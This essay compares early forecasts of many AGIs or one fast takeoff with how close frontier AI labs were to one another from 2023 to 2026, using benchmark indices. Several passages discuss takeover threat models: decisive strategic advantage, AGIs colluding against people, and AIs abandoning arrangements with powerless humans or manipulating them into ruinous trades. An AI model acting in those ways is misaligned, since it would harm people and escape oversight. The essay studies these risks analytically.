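# Several rival frontier AI labs, 2023 to 2026, compared with early forecasts of many AGIs or one fast takeoff

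## What the early writers predicted

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Between about 2008 and 2014, the few writers who took the prospect seriously disagreed about how many AGIs there would eventually be. Some imagined many AGIs of roughly equal power that would restrain one another. Others expected one project to pull far ahead of all the others within weeks or hours. The disagreement matters for safety because a group of comparable systems might be able to stop a dangerous one, but no one would be able to stop a system far ahead of the rest.

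The AI industry's development since 2023 has renewed interest in the disagreement. A *frontier lab* is a company whose best model is at or near the highest capability of any model at the time. Several frontier labs, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have traded the lead. The *lag* between two labs is the number of months between the leader reaching a level of capability and the follower reaching it. Advances spread between labs and to the public in several ways. Some developers release *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters other people can download and run, usually without the training data or code. Some use *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs so that it acquires some of the stronger model's abilities.

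This does not show that the writers who imagined many AGIs were right. Labs that are close in capability today could diverge once AI systems do most of the research, and labs could stay close without restraining each other. The early writers were also thinking of AGIs, mostly the systems themselves, and said little about rival companies and nothing about the models now on sale. *Mutual restraint*, in which actors or systems hold one another back from harmful conduct, therefore needs separate treatment for AI systems and for labs.

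A situation is *multipolar* when several actors have comparable capability and none can dictate to the rest. *Rough parity* means capabilities are close enough that no single actor or system could overpower the others combined. *Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A *fast local takeoff* happens inside one project in weeks or less and leaves everyone else behind.

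### Omohundro's social contract

Steve Omohundro is an American computer scientist best known for arguing that almost any advanced AI would come to protect itself and acquire resources, whatever its goals. On 22 February 2009 he gave a talk to an AI group in the San Francisco Bay Area, *Creating a Cooperative Future* (Omohundro 2009), about whether such systems could live together. He began with how conflict would affect a superintelligence's physical structure. A superintelligence with no rivals would arrange its matter compactly to save energy. If two were in conflict, each would make its own structure so complicated that the other had to waste resources sensing it, storing a model of it and predicting it.

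Omohundro relied on a conjecture from computer science, widely believed but unproven, that some problems are much harder to solve than to pose or to check. If that is right, a weaker entity can set puzzles that a stronger one lacks the resources to solve, and "some range" of weaker entities can survive alongside stronger ones. He called the resulting stalemate "Mutually Assured Distraction". It drains every side's resources, so each has a reason to prefer peace.

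Omohundro's slides also discussed the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, though both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. When the players know how many rounds they will play, a perfect reasoner betrays in the last round, therefore also in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Players with limited computing power can cooperate instead, and Omohundro suggested using up their processing on signals to each other.

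None of this shows that a peace would hold. In the slides, Omohundro also leaves questions open, such as whether the side with more matter and energy simply wins, and whether designers would have to build cooperation in from the start. The argument from hard puzzles applies to an attacker that needs to understand its target, but less clearly to one that can destroy the target without understanding it.

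His practical proposal was a social contract that its members would enforce. He modeled it on how immune systems protect multicellular bodies from cancer and how police and courts protect societies from crime. AIs, humans and hybrids of the two would monitor each other, and groups of them would enforce the rules. The contract would have to limit any individual's power and prevent certain kinds of collusion. The enforcers would need monitoring too, and members who failed to punish an offender would face punishment themselves. He also wanted technical safeguards, including systems that can reveal their source code and goals to others and systems with mathematically proven limits. People would need AIs to design much of this, and would first have to be able to trust those AIs.

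Omohundro assumed without argument that many AIs would exist. He listed a "complex ecosystem of humans, AIs, and hybrids" under the heading "Assumptions About the Future", and assumed that some members would be cooperative by design and some would not. He treated restraint as something for engineers to build within that ecosystem. He took the same position in later talks, whose abstracts are on his website, Self-Aware Systems. In a keynote at Oxford in December 2012, he again held that systems of different power could coexist, with physical counterparts of cryptography helping to maintain a balance of power. He conceded that agents whose only aim is destruction would be hard to bargain with, because they want little that anyone could offer them.

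### The community of AGIs and its conditions

Three years after the talk, Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt published *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), which turned the idea into advice for people building AGI. They were working on OpenCog, an open-source project that aimed at human-level AI. They thought it implausible that anyone could guarantee that a mind far beyond the human level would behave well, so they looked for measures that would improve the odds. The seventh was to create a mutually supportive community of AGIs, so that if one member "starts to go 'off the rails'", the others can correct it.

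They attached conditions, and the conditions carry most of the weight.

The argument requires the members to be roughly equal in power. Goertzel and Pitt credited this part of it to Omohundro's 2009 talk, but neither the abstract nor the slides of that talk include the requirement. Omohundro meant his argument about hard puzzles to show that unequal entities could coexist, and he asked for a limit on the power of any one of them. The requirement of rough equality seems to come from the 2012 paper.

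The members must also share roughly similar ethics, because without agreement on what counts as going astray, they have no shared basis for correcting anyone.

Goertzel and Pitt thought that community moderation would work better if each AGI could inspect and understand much of what the others were thinking, so they favoured designs that store knowledge in explicit form. Their ideal case was Cyc, a long-running project that encodes common sense as logical statements in one standard vocabulary, so that one copy could easily read another's reasoning. They added that most AGI researchers doubted a fully explicit design could ever reach advanced AGI with a feasible amount of computing power. OpenCog mixed explicit logic with components closer to neural networks. Its designers had planned, but not yet implemented, a scheme called Psynese to translate thoughts between copies. They expected this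 to be difficult because each copy would learn concepts that have no compact equivalent in shared symbols.

Finally, the community needs time to respond. Goertzel and Pitt admitted that if one member goes through a "hard takeoff", a sudden and drastic rise in its intelligence, and changes its ethics as it goes, the others would be powerless to defend their values. They suggested that a single member of a large and homogeneous community might still find it hard to take over the resources that the rest could use against it. They compared such a community to Bitcoin and to BitTorrent, a file-sharing network whose programs guard against users who take without giving. Both networks stay healthy as long as most of their nodes behave as the designers intended, and a lone participant has little chance of capturing enough nodes to change that. The comparison holds only while the rogue member is small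 relative to everyone else, so it again depends on the condition of equal power.

Goertzel and Pitt separately proposed gaining time by keeping the early stages of *recursive self-improvement* slow. In this process, AI does the research that makes the next AI better, so each gain speeds up the next. They wanted an AGI to modify itself only in constant contact with humans and other AGIs, and they accepted that this might slow its improvement. They wrote that the approach would work only if the builders gave the AGI a strong wish to consult others. If a badly designed AGI lacks that wish, the community may have less time to correct it.

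They also considered whether the distinction between one AGI and many is only a choice of architecture, since a community of AGIs might count as one AGI with a community inside it. They thought the distinction still had some substance when the AGIs deal with people and other software as separate entities. This matters for any later comparison with the industry, because a thousand copies of one model are numerous in one sense but share any flaw in its design.

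### Who forecast many AGIs, and who only wanted them

The 2012 paper is a list of recommendations, and its proposal for a community does not predict that one will form. The paper also discusses an "AGI Nanny", a single system of at least human-level intelligence with wide powers to watch and police the world until people understood AGI better. It sees no reason in principle why such a system could not succeed, but has no good answer to how it would come to power ethically. The paper considers it possible that one team could build a nanny while another raced ahead with a self-improving system, each working from its own version of the same code. This discussion suggests that the paper was not forecasting a balance among equals.

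Goertzel's best-known polemic of the period, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), attacked a view he attributed to the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied AGI safety. In the version reposted by the IEET, a technology think tank, the "Scary Idea" is that anyone who succeeds in building advanced AGI is highly likely to bring about an involuntary end to the human race. Goertzel reconstructed the argument as holding that an AGI without a provably safe design will probably have a hard takeoff, that the takeoff will probably produce a superhuman system, and that the vast majority of possible minds are not in harmony with human values, which are complex and fragile. He granted that the conclusion followed from the premises but rejected the premises. A person can reject them and still expect a single AGI to lead the world, provided that it turns out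 benevolent.

Goertzel stated his view more clearly in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), a written exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, the Singularity Institute's executive director. They discussed Omohundro's claim that advanced AIs will tend to seek resources and protect themselves. Goertzel objected that the claim held only if the future consisted of "a population of fairly distinct AIs competing for resources", which he doubted. As an alternative he mentioned a "mindplex", a network of minds with less individuality than human minds have now. He wrote this on 11 March 2012, a month after the paper on the community of AGIs appeared. The two texts are compatible, since the paper recommends AGIs that support one another and the doubt concerns AGIs that compete. But they make it hard to cite Goertzel as someone who foresaw separate, rival systems. Muehlhauser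 replied the next month that he too thought a population of distinct, competing AIs unlikely.

Goertzel also took rapid takeoff seriously. He told Muehlhauser that he mostly agreed with a paper arguing that there was a good chance of an "intelligence explosion", and that he had written an article himself on why one was probable.

J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who wrote about nanotechnology and machine ethics, comes closest to an actual forecast. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for dealing with dangerous AGI, reports that Hall expected a great variety of AGIs, with the morally designed ones keeping the unsafe ones in check. As described there, his forecast does not include equal power among the AGIs, though one could infer it from the moral systems' ability to restrain the others.

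| Writer | Many AGIs | Rough parity | Restraint among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omohundro, 2009 | Assumed | Not required; wanted a cap on individual power | Proposed, through a contract that members enforce |
| Goertzel and Pitt, 2012 | Recommended | Stated as a condition | Expected if the conditions hold |
| Goertzel, March 2012 | Doubted, for distinct and competing AIs | No forecast | No forecast |
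| Hall, as surveyed by Sotala and Yampolskiy | Forecast | No explicit forecast | Forecast |

Sotala and Yampolskiy objected that having AGIs police one another guards against a single system going wrong, but not against mistakes by the designers of most of the systems. In that case the AGIs might unite against people and leave each other alone. What counts as too fast also depends on the observer, so even a network a hundred times more intelligent than a purely human one could meet a still more sophisticated system that moved too fast for it. They granted that a community of AGIs might detect and stop a nascent takeoff better than humans could. But they concluded that the proposal needs a prior method for building AGIs with good values, and that it adds little to safety without one. This seems right as far as it goes, and it shows why similar ethics is the most demanding of the 2012 conditions,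 because competition alone can produce parity but not decent values.

They also reported the economist James Miller's argument that having more AGI developers would lead each to take more risks, rather than to mutual restraint, because each would expect somebody else to take the risk first if it did not. A similar concern was the subject of a 2013 mathematical model of AI races.

The hope that having many AIs would be safer than having one reached the industry in December 2015, when Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI. Part of their public case was that if AI spread widely, the many people and systems with good intentions would check the occasional bad actor. This argument is looser than the 2012 paper's, because it covers people who hold AI as well as AI systems and doesn't rely on the systems being able to inspect one another's minds.

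### Growth across an economy, or a jump inside one project

Writers used "hard takeoff" for different lengths of time. Stephan Bugaj and Goertzel distinguished a soft takeoff, slow enough for people to stay involved as AGIs outgrow them, from a hard takeoff lasting months or less. Sotala and Yampolskiy later extended the hard kind to a few years, arguing that society might fail to react properly even in that time. Whether a hard takeoff has happened therefore depends partly on which length is meant. Speed also doesn't determine where a takeoff happens, since a fast one could advance many projects together.

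That was roughly the position of Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. In a 1998 paper he suggested that machine intelligence might make the economy double in months rather than years. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that he nonetheless expected mainly an economic transition like the Industrial Revolution and doubted that it would be a major risk. In 2008 he debated the question on the blog *Overcoming Bias* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute. Hanson treated growth as a property of the whole economy, in which many firms make small improvements, sell them, and copy and build on one another's work, so no single firm leaves the rest behind. He saw no strong reason for AI to be an exception.

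Hall reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. He argued that an AGI that spent all its resources improving itself in isolation would fall behind the society around it, so it would do better to specialise and trade for what it could not do well. A community of AGIs that traded with each other could improve very fast as a group and leave humans behind, even though no single AGI would outpace the others.

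Yudkowsky's argument starts with natural selection, which improved the human brain over a very long time while itself staying essentially the same. People have since improved their thinking in some ways, but they have never been able to rewrite the mental machinery that does the thinking. A mind that could edit itself would change this, because each improvement would also improve the mind making the improvements. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that the argument also requires that there be powerful changes that considerably raise the rate at which such a mind can keep improving.

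The argument as stated implies only that growth would be fast. For the takeoff to happen inside one project, self-improvements would also have to stay with the project that made them, a claim Yudkowsky defended in the 2008 debate. If they leaked or were sold, rivals would improve too. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) developed his case for rapid growth further. The claim about leakage is probably the easiest part of his position to compare with events, since one can observe how long an advance stays with the lab that made it. The comparison is limited because today's advances mostly come from human researchers, who change jobs and read each other's papers, and an AI rewriting itself in private might leak far less.

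Automation of research could also hide a takeoff until late. Suppose the automated part of the work takes no time and humans must still do a share *h* of it. Research then runs at 1/*h* times its former speed. Cutting the human share to half doubles the speed, which looks manageable. Cutting it to 1% makes research a hundred times faster than when humans did everything, and fifty times faster than at the halfway mark (Sotala and Yampolskiy put this last step at ninety-nine times). They warned that the modest early gains could create a false sense of security. Similarly, they warned that a takeoff might look soft for ten years until a breakthrough in computing hardware turned it hard.

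The early writers expected a leading project to need only modest resources. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that he aimed to build a human-level AGI with computing resources that were already feasible. He described the OpenCog design as perhaps half implemented and said that he spent much of his time on other AI work to pay the mortgage. Hardware seemed to be ahead of software. In November 2012 the fastest supercomputer performed about 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second, while estimates of the human brain's capacity ranged from 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second (the units do not convert reliably). If the trend continued, whoever found the right program would have a *hardware overhang*, meaning that enough cheap computing would already exist to run thousands or millions of AGIs at once. Some writers inferred that a team could develop AGI in secret more easily than a state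 could develop nuclear weapons. Sotala and Yampolskiy were less sure, because cutting-edge research tends to require large investments that outsiders may notice.

Cheap computing could lead to one leader or several, because the first project with the right program could multiply its AGIs almost at once, and so could a rival that copied the program. Expensive computing limits the number of contenders from the start and makes a sudden jump by an obscure team less likely.

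In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a *decisive strategic advantage* as a lead, in technology and other respects, large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. Whether a lead of a given length provides that much power depends on how fast capability grows during takeoff. A follower six months behind is a serious rival if takeoff lasts ten years, but if it lasts two weeks, the leader finishes before the follower has begun.

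The writers who expected shared growth also thought law could restrain AGIs, without AGIs having to inspect each other's minds. Hanson wanted humans and AGIs to live under laws that both had an interest in upholding. People would then need to worry less about what AGIs valued and more about whether they respected property. Miller compared the hoped-for outcome to retirement, with humanity keeping a small fraction of a vastly larger stock of wealth, much as old people keep their savings after they stop working. Sotala and Yampolskiy answered that AGIs might have no reason to keep such an arrangement once humans had negligible power. They cited the economic historian Gregory Clark on British working horses, whose number fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million in 1924, because the wage at which a horse could still find work no longer paid for its feed. AGIs could also respect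 every property right and still talk people into ruinous trades. Sotala and Yampolskiy added that in a soft takeoff with many competing AGIs, the systems least burdened by regard for human values might win.

### Claims that evidence can test

These positions contain separate predictions, and a writer can be right about one and wrong about another. All the predictions concern AGI, so the labs' record since 2023 tests them only partly. It can show whether the mechanisms the writers relied on are operating in the industry trying to build AGI. The middle columns of the table below contain forecasts, except where the wording marks an assumption, a condition or a recommendation.

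| Subject | Writers who pictured many AGIs or shared growth | Writers who pictured one project far ahead | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of leaders | Hall: a great variety of AGIs. Omohundro: an ecosystem, as an assumption | Yudkowsky: one project leaves the rest behind | How many labs hold or share first place, and for how long |
| Size of gaps | Goertzel and Pitt: roughly equal power, as a condition. Omohundro: some inequality is tolerable | Bostrom: a gap could grow large enough for complete domination | The lag between leader and followers, in months, and whether it is shrinking |
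| Spread of advances | Hanson and Hall: trade and copying carry gains across the economy | Yudkowsky: self-improvements stay inside the project that made them | How soon rivals and open-weight models match a new capability |
| Resources needed | Goertzel: feasible computing and a working design may be enough | Hardware overhang: once the program exists, the computers are already there | The cost of a frontier model and the number of organisations able to pay it |
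| Speed | Hanson: an economy that doubles in months. Goertzel and Pitt: a slow start, as a recommendation | Yudkowsky: a rapid jump once a mind can rewrite itself | The pace of capability gains, and whether automated research quickens it |
| Restraint | Goertzel and Pitt: AGIs with similar ethics correct a stray, under conditions. Hanson: law and property | No rival is strong enough to restrain the leader | Cases in which one AI system, or one lab, stops or fails to stop another |

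## How close the leading labs are to one another

The early writers disagreed about how much inequality a group of AGIs could survive. Comparing their views with the industry's record requires measuring how far apart the labs are. Besides the lag in months, one can measure the gap in score and tenure. The gap in score is the number of points between two models on the same test, and tenure is the time a model spends in first place before another overtakes it. These measures can give different results. A small gap in score can mean a long lag if progress is slow, and short tenures may only mean that one company releases new models often.

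### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

No single test covers the whole period since 2023, because models from that year score close to zero on the hardest tests of 2026 and the newest models get nearly everything right on the old ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and resembles item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had taken different exams.

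As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the calculation gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The score it expects the model to get on the benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α(C − D)</sup>)

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how fast the score climbs on either side of that point. In Epoch's example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more points of capability on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

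Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by fitting them to the observed scores. It then fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so it makes no sense to call a model at 166 one per cent better than a model at 164. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to get a rating, which excludes models that have taken only tests far too easy or too hard for them.

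Every rating has a 90% interval, and the intervals are wide for the top models. In Epoch AI's table for mid-June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had a rating of 161.3 (158.4 to 170.3) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had a rating of 161.0 (158.2 to 169.2). Overlapping intervals do not prove that two models are equal, because an error in a benchmark's estimated difficulty shifts both ratings in the same direction. Epoch has since moved to a Bayesian version of the index. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says this version gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models.

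### Time in first place

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus ended that run in February 2024, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, which reports an analysis by Epoch's Jaeho Lee. Epoch AI found that the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. By June 2026 the lead had changed hands 17 times, and the median leader had stayed on top for about seven weeks.

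These figures seem to count models rather than companies, which changes what they mean. The table below is based on the highest-rated model at each date in Epoch's June 2026 data, with tenures calculated from the release dates.

| Model in first place | Company | Released | ECI | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 61 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 October 2025 | 150.5 | 42 |
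| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 153.4 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 154.7 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 157.9 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 161.3 | Still first in mid-June |

The leading model here again typically stayed on top for about seven weeks, but only two of the six changes passed the lead from one company to another. OpenAI held first place for all but 23 days of those ten months. The seven-week figure therefore mostly reflects OpenAI replacing its own models, not several labs taking turns.

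Epoch rates GPT-5.3 Codex only 0.3 points above Claude Opus 4.6, though, which Anthropic released on the same day. That gap is far smaller than the uncertainty in either rating, and with slightly different benchmarks Anthropic might have held the lead for that month. Tenure depends on who is first by any margin, so it is the least informative of the three measures when the margins are this small.

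### From points to months

The time lag between two labs can be estimated by dividing the gap in their scores by the yearly rise in the best score. In September 2026 Epoch scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, at 165. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives revised ratings of 166 and 164, which leave the gap at two points. Epoch estimates that the best score rises by about 14 points a year, so two points amount to a lag of about 1.7 months. As a rough check, the best score rose 16 points in the 13 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, or about 15 a year, which shortens the lag by only a few days.

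The conversion assumes that a follower advances steadily, but labs advance in jumps. On 8 June 2026, Anthropic's best model in Epoch's table was Claude Opus 4.8, three points behind GPT-5.5 Pro, which converts to a lag of about eleven weeks. The next day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and the gap fell to 0.3 points, or about a week. Anthropic had nearly matched GPT-5.5 Pro 47 days after its release, so the observed lag was between the two converted figures.

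Google's position changed even more. In February 2026, its Gemini 3.1 Pro was less than a point behind the leader. By mid-June, it was still Google's highest-rated model in the table, and the gap had grown to six points, equivalent to a lag of a little over five months. A company can therefore fall from nearly level to five months behind by going a few months without releasing a new flagship model.

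In November, Anthropic released a new flagship, Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI released its own, GPT-6.2 Astra. The two models top the Epoch index, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Zvi reports in *AI #195*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, that they have the same rating.

### The Artificial Analysis ranking

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a second widely used ranking, the Intelligence Index. Its fifth version, introduced on 27 October (Artificial Analysis, 2026), averages nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. Evaluations with private questions or answers account for 60% of the weight, which makes it harder for labs to train their models on the test.

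At the end of November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with a score of 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second at 62, five points higher than GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, was third at 61 (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

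Even the four-point gap between first and third place depends on how much effort users set the models to spend on a task. Fable 5.2 reaches 65 only at maximum effort. Zvi points out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the leaders tie at 62 one step lower. At maximum effort, Fable 5.2 takes 44 minutes and costs $26.54 per task, while Neon at its top setting takes about 21 minutes and costs $6.44. The effort setting can matter more than the choice of lab. In October, Artificial Analysis measured Claude Opus 5.5 at 35 on low effort and 58 on maximum, which cost ten times as much.

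It is fair to call these three companies level. The others trail by amounts that are harder to state. When the new version came out in October, OpenAI and Anthropic held the top five places and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was next at 50. Moonshot, a Chinese company, led the open-weight group at 46 with a model whose weights it had not yet released. The best downloadable models, from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai, scored 32. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* put the American lead over China at about seven months in April 2026. Elon Musk's xAI was far behind on Epoch's index that month, with Grok 4.3 Beta at 148.9, slightly below what GPT-5 had reached eight months earlier.

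Membership of the leading group also changes. In early September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Meta as the third lab. On 30 September Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its first model above its smaller Flash class in over seven months. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) scored it at 53 on the version of the index then in use, level with GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Google's previous large model. Four weeks later Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put another Google model in first place. Google, which had been five months behind in June, held the lead for about twelve days.

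### Where the scores mislead

Two models that have nearly mastered a benchmark will get similar scores on it, even if one is more capable. By Epoch's formula, a model rated 166 should score 98.7% on ARC-AGI, which has a difficulty of 145.4, and a model rated 164 should score 98.0%. On a benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 165, the two models should score about 55% and 45%.

In October, Artificial Analysis replaced several tests in its Intelligence Index with harder ones. The models were the same as in September, but the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Google's Argon had tied with GPT-6 Astra at 53 on the old version, but on the new one Astra scored 57 and Argon 50.

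The measured gap between two models depends partly on which questions a test includes. For the physics evaluation CritPt, Artificial Analysis started with 70 questions and dropped the 30 that seven frontier models had solved in every attempt. On the remaining 40, Astra scored 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%. If both models would also solve the 30 easy questions, their scores on the full set would be about 84% and 78%. On that assumption, dropping the easy questions nearly doubles the gap, from about 6 points to 11. Either set can be the right one to use, depending on whether the aim is to compare the models across physics problems or only on those that some models still fail.

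The labs also have different strengths, which a single average doesn't show. In the October results, five companies each led at least one of the nine evaluations: Anthropic led four, OpenAI two, and Google, Meta and Moonshot one each. Moonshot, 12 points behind overall, had the best score on a test of work in a computer terminal. Epoch AI computes separate ratings for particular fields, and its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that these show how the choice of benchmarks affects a model's rating. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra held the record in mathematics at 170 but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a similar profile. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked it first overall among the new models they tested on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and law, but called it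 bad at software engineering.

Results also depend on the harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its commands. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* reports that the model scored 12.8% on SWE-sweep, a coding benchmark, with a simple harness and 39.0% with Antigravity, Google's own product. This threefold difference is larger than most differences between the leading labs' models. Testing every model with the same harness compares the models more fairly, but customers use the products, so a company that builds better software around an equal model has an advantage.

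On some tasks one lab is far ahead. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a benchmark in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.6% for Anthropic's previous model. In about ten weeks, Anthropic went from slightly behind OpenAI to more than double OpenAI's score. Anthropic says it never explicitly trained Fable 5.2 on some of the robot tasks it can now do. An average over many tests can stay smooth even when one ability jumps like this.

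It is hard to tell how long such a lead lasts. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Fable 5.2, and Artificial Analysis scored Astra at 79 and Fable 5.2 at 75 on its own robotics test, which is still in preview. This makes a lasting lead in robot control look less likely, but it doesn't show that OpenAI caught up on RoboDojo, because RoboDojo is a different test and Artificial Analysis considers its own too easy for the leading models.

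### Models that labs hold back

Public rankings cover models that companies release or let outsiders test. If a lab keeps its best model private, the ranking shows where the lab was some months ago.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find software vulnerabilities without human help. It gave the model to selected partners, who used it to find and fix bugs in their own software before any public release. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before Mythos. Other models may have contributed, but the increase suggests that a model not available to the public was having large effects.

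Anyone judging by public models in mid-April would have missed this ability. That changed on 23 April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public. The UK government's AI Security Institute found it the most capable model so far on individual cyber tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) judged it about as good as Mythos, or slightly worse, at carrying out a cyberattack. OpenAI must have had GPT-5.5 well under way when Anthropic made its announcement. Both labs were probably further along than their public models suggested, and the gap between them was smaller than Anthropic's announcement alone implied.

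OpenAI's mathematics is harder to judge. In October 2026 the company published solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems, which Zvi mentions in passing in *AI #190*. The solutions came from an unreleased model, so outsiders could not test it against its rivals. In late November, Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and that Google was producing proofs too. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI was weeks ahead in mathematics or only published first, because they don't have access to the models each lab was using in October.

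Labs hold models back for different reasons, with different effects on the rankings. Zvi's *AI #188* reports that OpenAI pulled GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned release because of alignment failures, meaning that the model did not reliably behave as its developers intended. Until mid-November, the rankings therefore compared rivals' newest models with an OpenAI flagship that already had an unreleased successor. In other cases, a company sells one version widely and restricts another. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, and only verified organisations can use it. OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. That model found 81 previously unknown, serious flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

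A model can lead a ranking without being available to the public, as Gemini 4 Carbon did throughout its time in first place. Only selected users had access when Artificial Analysis ranked it first on 28 October. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates Carbon's public release to 10 November, one day after Anthropic released the model that displaced it.

Public scores can therefore understate the gap between labs if the leader holds back more than its rivals do, or overstate it if a lab that seems to trail has a better model that outsiders haven't measured. The error can't be larger than the progress a lab makes between finishing a model and letting outsiders measure it. At 14 points a year, a three-month delay hides 3.5 points, which is more than the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in September.

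### Companies, models and AGIs

The rankings show that three labs have roughly equal models. How close the companies are also depends on money, staff, computing power and whatever they have not released. If two companies have equally good models, the one with twice as many chips can run twice as many copies, or finish training its next model sooner. For example, Google's models were months behind in June 2026, but the company had the means to retake the lead by October. Companies with equal public models could also be unequal if one has internal systems that are speeding up its research, and in that case even a short lead could grow.

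Goertzel and Pitt's argument requires parity among AGIs, which no ranking measures because none of the ranked models is an AGI. Hong tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Two models can have the same rating and share the same large gaps in ability. The first lab to close those gaps might gain an advantage that earlier scores would not have predicted.

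It is also unclear what to count. In an Anthropic experiment, Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 subagents over eight days to produce a simple operating system. If the subagents were all copies of one model, they shared its flaws and could hardly serve as the community that corrects a stray member. Models from separate companies are better candidates, since a flaw in one need not be in the others. But Goertzel and Pitt meant equality of power. The nine evaluations in the Intelligence Index measure how well each model does its assigned work, and none of them involves one model trying to stop another.

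## How quickly advances reach rivals and the public

Several labs can have roughly equal models because each makes the same discoveries independently or because they learn from one another. Which explanation is right matters for judging whether improvements spread through an industry, as Hanson expected, or stay inside one project, as Yudkowsky expected of an AI that improves itself.

### How labs learn from one another

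A lab can read a rival's published methods, hire its staff, and build on the same hardware and model designs. It can also train on the rival's outputs, or pursue a line of research because it knows the rival has succeeded with it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how much such copying can help labs with a tenth of the leaders' computing power. In 2025, for example, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) combined.

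Published methods spread quickly, though not instantly. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, with limited public information. A copier first has to find out which details matter and then train a new model, which might take another three months while the leader keeps advancing. Even though they can read about other labs' work, MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more computing power on experiments to find out what works than on final training runs. Publication also helps the leaders, who can apply ideas from smaller labs' papers with more chips.

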